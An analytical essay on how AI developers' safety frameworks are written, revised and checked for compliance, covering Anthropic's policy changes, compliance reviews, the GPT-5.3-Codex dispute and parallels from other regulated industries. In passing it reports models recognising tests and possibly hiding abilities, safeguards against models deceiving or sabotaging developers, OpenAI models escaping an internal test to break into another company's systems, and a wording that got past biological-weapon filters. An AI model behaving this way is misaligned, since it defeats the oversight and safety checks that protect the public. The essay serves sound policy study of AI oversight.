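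In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls global risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". In the report itself, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. They also report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Even a precise threshold would not be triggered if tests missed the ability.

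### What a vague promise and a precise one would forbid

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains a precise commitment and a vague one in the same table cell. Both concern models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for such models, which it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic introduced.

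If Anthropic replaced the classifiers with a faster set that let through twice as many dangerous requests, it would break its promise, and anyone able to run the same attacks against both sets could show this. A breach of another item in the same list, "a number of noteworthy security controls", would be much harder to show because the phrase does not identify the controls.

In the same cell, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting a more ambitious standard that it recommends to the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee this, because attackers adapt. If its models did make small teams more dangerous, Anthropic would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a promise. Its caution is reasonable,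 since no company can promise that nobody will ever get around its filters. But it could still promise to do something specific when that happens, such as withdrawing the model within a week.

A commitment can also be precise without being binding. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, by the company's own assessment. The deadline and the comparison would have made failure fairly easy to recognise. But Anthropic describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments, so missing the deadline would not have breached its policy.

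### When the company can rewrite the rule

A developer that writes its own standard can come into compliance by changing either its conduct or the text. Anthropic's public log of amendments (Anthropic, 2026) contains a small example. An early version of its policy set a three-month interval between model evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late, disclosed this itself, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. It explained that the extra time would avoid rushed and poorer tests, and it may well be right. But the change also means that a round finished after five months would comply, when it would have been two months late under the old rule.

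Another amendment narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers model theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. If a skilled employee now stole a model for personal profit, the theft would not show that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard.

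Some standards can weaken without anyone editing them. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and that Google DeepMind had left itself room to justify a release on the grounds that it added little to the risk from competitors' models. Under such clauses, each company's duties shrink when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

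Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the old policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each one. The old policy also required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the original wording reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations by itself, though it promises to keep in line with them in some cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

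Suppose a new model could replace one of the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, and Anthropic's safeguards would stop an amateur from misusing it but not a well-funded team. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level or pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers defend such a model even against well-funded teams. But its own plan requires only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Anthropic could keep training and release the model if it met its other duties, such as publishing a risk report. An inspector would have recorded this conduct as a breach in January 2026 but could record it as compliance today.

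Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". In the current policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would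 set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Anthropic also explained that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a fair point in its favour, because an easy definition would have kept the appearance of a strict rule. Instead, it published the demanding standard and admitted that it could not promise to meet it. Its compliance record may still be much the same as under an easy definition, because Anthropic now binds itself mainly to what it thinks it can achieve alone, like states that sign only the treaties they expect to keep.

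Its critics replied that a pledge has little value if a company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected the company to do nothing for safety that would much interfere with its business plans. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse a change made in version 3.0 of the policy.

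Holden Karnofsky, who took significant responsibility for the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to amend the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the piece objected that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional, and could have written the condition into the commitment if it had meant one.

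The previous version partly supports both sides. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, so the promise had an exception. But a competitor had to act first, and Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic accepts that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless competitors continue, has not yet arisen. It removed the pledge in advance instead of waiting to use the exception.

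Anthropic paused on 30 November 2026, although no pledge required it to. It stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described both delays as costly and the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. This is evidence against the prediction that the company would do nothing to interfere with its business. But Anthropic can end such a pause whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the measures, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and under a policy with no duty to pause, everyone else has to rely on developers' willingness.

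### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers know things about their models that few officials do, such as which tests bring out a hidden ability and which filters fail. They can also revise a rule in weeks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while Europe's technical standards for AI were still late. Its earlier policy also seems to have changed its conduct. Anthropic reports that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its own ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. This is the company's account of its own success, but it identifies a specific safeguard built to meet a specific rule.

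SaferAI's scores can be used to roughly test whether technical knowledge leads to better rules. Stelling and colleagues class five of the twelve companies as leaders in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If knowledge helps, these five should score higher than the other seven, especially on technical matters. Averaging the published scores gives the following results.

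| Dimension | Average of the five leading developers | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 11% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 24% | 12% |
| Risk treatment | 26% | 17% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% |

The leading developers score about twice as high as the others on finding and analysing risks but only slightly higher on governance, as expected if the argument from knowledge is right. Twelve companies are too few to establish the cause, and the leaders may write more careful frameworks because they face more public pressure. Even so, the scores are some reason to involve developers in setting thresholds and designing tests.

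The current standards don't show that developers should have the final word. The five leading developers average only 24% on risk analysis, where their expertise should help most. They may have a good excuse for not setting a numerical limit on a danger that nobody knows how to measure, but not for lacking an internal auditor. Banks have long had internal auditors and risk officers, and appointing them requires no new technical knowledge.

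Quick revisions can weaken a standard as easily as improve it. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, that revised their frameworks during the study, and found that both had loosened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold for models that accelerate AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but the later version mentions only substantial acceleration over "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, had no specific capability thresholds.

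Anthropic's freedom to revise its standards has also let it strengthen them. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also published its reasons for version 3.0 at length, which neither xAI nor Google DeepMind did for the changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised. Readers can use those reasons to judge whether Anthropic's changes reflect something it has learned, but they cannot block the changes.

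The law strengthens these standards only to a limited extent. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic regards its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses such laws partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. In that policy, Anthropic argues that third parties, rather than developers, should probably decide which companies must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough.

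## How is compliance checked, and when can it not be settled?

To check whether a developer has followed its safety framework, an outsider needs evidence of what the developer did and must decide what counts as following the framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could do both. It focuses on reviews that developers commission voluntarily, which Anthropic and G42 had committed to by May 2025.

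### Who reviews, and what they see

No single kind of firm is well suited to reviewing compliance. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking compliance and handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or other experts. The developer would still pay for the review, so a reviewer that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A reviewer that also sells the developer other services has a conflict of interest.

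Homewood and colleagues sort evidence of compliance into four tiers. Suppose a framework requires a safety team to approve every release. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, would show that the team exists. Procedural evidence, such as an approval email, would show that someone on the team approved the release. Operational evidence, such as an interview with staff, might reveal that the team had only an hour to read the test report. Technical evidence, such as the test results, would show whether the report described the model accurately.

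The more of this evidence reviewers see, the more confident they can be in their findings, but the more they could leak. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the release going ahead.

A company could truthfully announce that it had passed a review even if the review was very limited. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence. The company publicly acknowledges that the review took place but delays no actions, whatever the firm finds. In the most thorough version, reviewers use all four tiers of evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

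### One promise, three verdicts

The result also depends on how the reviewer turns a promise into something checkable. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods, and an invented case shows how these methods can give different results.

A developer promises to keep each model's safety case accurate after release. The safety case for its latest model depends on the claim that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons. In March a user reports a wording that gets past the filters. Nobody reads the report for three weeks, because the staff who sort user feedback are busy with a launch. The two employees responsible for the safety case then repair the filters and correct the document within a day. In June they deal with a similar report in two days.

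The simplest method is to grade the promise as it stands, either pass/fail or on a scale with a middle grade. The safety case was wrong for about three weeks and right for nearly all the rest of the year, so a reviewer might call the developer partially compliant. If the only grades were pass and fail, two competent reviewers could easily disagree.

A reviewer can instead check a list of specific controls that the developer or a firm it hires draws up beforehand. For a promise like this one, Homewood and colleagues give five sample controls: two designated monitors for the safety case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting about the safety case after each release. The developer has all five, so it complies even though its feedback system worked slowly in March, because the list requires only that the system exist.

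The third method rates the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale. The usual target is level three, at which a company has fully defined a process, carries it out consistently and has measures to check its quality. This developer has written its process down and repeats it, but its response times vary widely and it doesn't record them, so the reviewer places it at level two.

| Method | What the reviewer asks | Verdict |
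|---|---|---|
| Grade the promise directly | Was the safety case accurate? | Partially compliant |
| Check specific controls | Do the five arrangements exist? | Compliant |
| Rate the maturity of the process | Is the process consistent and measured? | Noncompliant |

None of these reviewers has made a mistake. Direct grading is cheap and easy for outsiders to understand, but it depends a lot on the reviewer's opinion. With controls, staff know exactly what to do and what to fix, but a reviewer who relies on them can miss any problem that isn't on the list. Reviewers usually test only a random selection of controls. If the developer had skipped its quarterly threat reviews, a reviewer who tested three of the five controls would have a 40% chance of missing this. A maturity rating can reveal a bad habit before it causes serious trouble, but a company with an excellent process can still have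 a safety case that is wrong. In a voluntary review, the developer helps choose the method and so has some influence over the verdict.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Most researchers have no access to a developer's emails or test logs, so they have to work from public documents. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models, share information about risks and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

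The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

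The companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got full credit automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 23%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The next lowest average, 34%, was for offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

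A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public proof, so the company may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. The 17% could therefore reflect weak security, secrecy or both.

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government,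 but the researchers could not tell whether members shared information about risks there.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how they met each commitment, partly so the public can tell.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A case from February 2026 shows that compliance can be hard to settle even when the rule is public and the developer has explained its conduct. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its framework. A High model can, for example, carry out a complete cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help.

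Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, and the company did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities.

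OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework required these safeguards only when a High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had already taken this position in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI conceded in a note there that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model used inside the company needs the safeguards, regardless of autonomy. It promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework.

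The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row describes a dangerous capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to get around its controls could prevent the company from tracking and reducing every other risk.

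The critics' reading is more natural. The safeguards column requires protection against misuse only "for external deployment", and OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy in the same way. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release.

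The text also gives OpenAI some support. The heading of the safeguards column describes the guidelines as "risk-specific", and under the framework staff are supposed to identify the plausible ways harm could occur before choosing safeguards. If a model can't work alone for long, the misalignment risk in the neighbouring column may not arise. A second table, on long-range autonomy, lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for autonomous models that are High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if every model rated High in cybersecurity already needed such safeguards, although it would still add something for biology, where a High rating alone does not trigger them.

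The framework also allows a developer to cite a model's lack of autonomy as evidence that misalignment is under control. OpenAI might therefore have complied even under its critics' reading of the framework if it had made that argument in a formal report. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, according to the spokesperson Nolan quoted. So the two sides may have differed more over whether OpenAI had to prove its case formally than over what it had to do.

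It would have been difficult to prove whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test for this and used other tests as proxies. The outside evidence it reports is mixed. A US government testing centre observed the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis, but Irregular, a security company, found that the model could not solve any challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, since an earlier and less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

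Two uncertainties therefore affect the verdict, one about what the rule means and one about what the model could do.

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Critics' reading:** every model rated High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| **OpenAI's reading:** only autonomous models rated High need them | No breach | Probably a breach |

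The breaches are probable rather than certain because OpenAI had some protection in place. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

Even the "High" rating was slightly uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level and was treating it as High as a precaution. It also stated that it was activating the associated safeguards, so it could hardly argue that a precautionary rating carried no duties.

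No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the allegation. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model goes on sale, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project.

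The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly worked alone for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

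That threshold is also ambiguous. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report. It later began monitoring all agentic uses of a newer model, Astra, for misalignment, including during training. This is a substantial safeguard, but it can't show whether the company complied in February.

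### When the record depends on the wording

Suppose the Attorney General investigated the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and announced that he had found no breach. OpenAI's safeguards might have been sufficient, the model might not have needed them, or the framework might have been worded too loosely for anyone to prove a breach. The public would see the same finding in all three cases, though in the third it would result from the framework's wording rather than OpenAI's conduct.

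Homewood and colleagues anticipate that a reviewer who lacks enough information to interpret a commitment may have to report that compliance can't be determined. How a regulator counts such cases can greatly change the result it reports. If a regulator examines ten developers, confirms that four complied, proves that one did not, and cannot decide about the other five, it could accurately report either that 90% had no proven breach or that only 40% had demonstrably complied. The first figure would rise if developers made their frameworks vaguer, because some proven breaches would become undecided cases.

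Developers have a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's earlier policy, under which he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the same pressure exists wherever a company decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold that would delay a release.

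A precise limit makes it clear whether a score is too high, but a company can still dispute which models the limit covers. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

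In Google's case, compliance depended on whether it had a new model to evaluate. Google promises in its framework to run fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated reasoning mode called Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test where the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had also run further ones. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Both accounts come from a group that campaigns against the companies' conduct, so they are not neutral, but the figures and wording they rely on are specific enough to check.

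Clearer drafting would settle some of these disputes. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with commitments that take effect under stated conditions, and having reviewers list every commitment that needs clarification. In OpenAI's case, one more clause in the safeguards column would have made clear whether autonomy was a condition, but determining whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous would still have required a test and a passing score.

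A law could also specify in advance which side unclear wording counts against. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would have favoured the Midas Project's reading. It would give developers a reason to write more clearly, though it might also encourage them to promise less.

### Adherence and adequacy

Two state laws are set to strengthen outside checking. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. How much these laws add depends on what auditors have to assess. They could assess adherence, which is whether a developer followed its framework, or adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the developer carries it out are good enough to control the danger.

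A developer can pass either audit and fail the other. For example, a developer that promises to test its filters every week but tests them every ten days fails the adherence audit, even if the filters are excellent.

Gallagher describes a framework that might produce the opposite result. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework defines risk levels but, in her view, attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. An auditor judging whether the framework is adequate would have to ask whether it could keep the risk acceptable without binding safeguards.

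The Illinois requirement is best understood as calling for audits of adherence, which compare a developer's conduct with its commitments. Auditing whether those commitments are good enough requires an outside standard, and there is no agreed one for frontier AI. California's registry does not itself require either kind of audit. It concerns who the auditors are, which could help with problems such as incompetence and conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor can still only apply the standard it is given.

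Regular compliance audits would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal tests would have had to choose between the two readings or report that it could not. The public would have learned more from either result than from the Attorney General's silence. But an annual audit could come many months after a release, and the auditor would have had no better test for long-range autonomy than OpenAI did unless it developed its own.

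Audits of adequacy would be more valuable but harder to do well. Gallagher compares the situation with financial accounting, where an expert body overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the audited companies, writes the rules. She also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's objection that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He may well be right about detailed technical rules, but an auditor can notice some weaknesses without a finished rulebook. For example, anyone assessing the adequacy of OpenAI's framework before February 2026 could have asked how the company would detect long-range autonomy in a model, and learned that it had no robust way to do so.

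## What does experience in other industries show?

Chemical plants, cars and workshops have harmed enough people over enough years that researchers can compare compliance with harm. They can check whether plants that joined a safety scheme or were inspected went on to do less damage than similar plants. Some schemes pass this test, and others fail it even though almost everyone complied.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

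In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, such as those for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but set no limits on plants' emissions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste either by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

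Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

To find out whether membership made a difference, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and line of business. This let them compare members with non-members without penalising firms for being large or making a product that is dirty to manufacture.

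Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but that does not show that Responsible Care worked. Members, which were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. In one comparison, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. In another, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore more confident that membership did not help than that it did harm.

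King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined the programme for protection. A member could cite its membership after an accident as proof that it took care, and outsiders found it harder to pick out the worst polluters when every member had made the same promises. The data are also consistent with other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, or the programme may have mainly pushed non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them.

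*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, used a different method and reached a still less favourable result. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

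The evidence on accidents is better for the programme. Over the same years, membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on how the analysis adjusts for firms' choice to join. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, while a steady leak mostly harms its neighbours. If so, the programme helped where members already had a strong motive to improve and needed advice more than pressure.

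In 2005 the association made every member obtain a certificate from an independent third party, the reform that critics had wanted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The certifiers may also have confirmed that management systems existed without making the plants any safer.

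### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no numerical target and no real penalty. Europe's rules on carbon dioxide from cars had both, but still cut emissions much less than the official figures suggested.

Until 2017 the European Union measured a new car's emissions in a laboratory test that lasted about 20 minutes. In 2009 it set manufacturers binding targets for the average result across their new cars, with a fine for each gram over the limit. New cars met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early.

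The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers used on the road. The 2018 update in its *From Laboratory to Road* series covered about 1.3 million cars, using drivers' fuel logs, company fleet records and motoring magazines' road tests. On average, new cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. People who log their fuel may drive differently from other drivers, but a steady difference could not explain why the gap grew.

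The growing gap is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The law is now better known in a simpler form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A little algebra shows why. Let *M* be a car's official figure, *R* its emissions on the road, and *T* the part of its road emissions that the test misses. Then

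*M* = *R* − *T*

While *T* stays constant, any fall in the official figure (*M*) reflects an equal fall on the road (*R*). But once the fine depends on *M*, a manufacturer gains as much from adding a gram to *T* as from cutting a gram from *R*, and adding to *T* is often cheaper.

The average official figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017. Applying the ICCT's gaps gives rough road figures of 184 and 165 grams. The official figure fell by 51 grams, but emissions on the road fell by only about 19. The other 32 grams came from growth in *T*. Cars did get cleaner, so the test still had some value, but it exaggerated the improvement by a factor of more than two.

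Much of this was legal. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could charge the battery fully before the test, choose tyres that rolled easily, run the test near the warm end of the permitted range and declare a result up to 4% below the one it measured. It could also choose technology that suited the test. An engine that switches off at a standstill saves more fuel in a test in which the car stands still for about a quarter of the time than on a motorway.

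Volkswagen used fraud to pass official emissions tests. In 2015 the company admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a test and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. US law prohibits such software, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

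A court can punish a company that cheats, but it has no grounds to punish one that prepares skilfully and lawfully for a bad test, so the regulator has to improve the test. The EU began to introduce a longer and more realistic one in 2017. The ICCT later estimated from German data that the gap between official and real-world fuel use grew from about 8% for cars new in 2018 to 14% for those new in 2022. Since 2021 the EU has also required new cars to carry meters that record the fuel they use on the road, which are much harder to prepare for than a laboratory test.

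### Keeping the form and losing the purpose

Organisations can obey a rule without serving its purpose, which is known as symbolic compliance. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Courts then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had acted fairly, even where its treatment of staff had not changed. Such structures are sometimes useful, since a grievance office can win someone back her job, but their existence alone does not show that they are.

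Doreen McBarnet studied companies and tax advisers who satisfied the exact words of a rule while defeating its aim, which she called creative compliance. In one typical scheme, a British company that wanted to hide its debts would borrow through another firm that it controlled in practice. The second firm was designed to fall just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary, so the company could follow the rules and still mislead investors by leaving that firm's debts off its balance sheet.

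Vague rules encourage symbolic compliance, because the company can decide what counts as obeying them. Responsible Care's duty to keep reducing waste, for example, was vague enough that using less office paper could count. When a rule is precise, the risk is creative compliance, because the company knows exactly what the rule requires. The car test was so precise that engineers could design for its exact conditions, down to the temperature of the room. Similarly, an AI developer that had to block 99% of a fixed set of attacks would have a reason to train its filters on that set.

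### Inspections that reduced injuries

Studies of workplace safety provide some of the best evidence that enforcement can reduce harm. Researchers usually struggle to measure the effect of inspections because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Inspections can look useless because these workplaces have more injuries than average, or effective because their injury rates tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

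Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for their cost.

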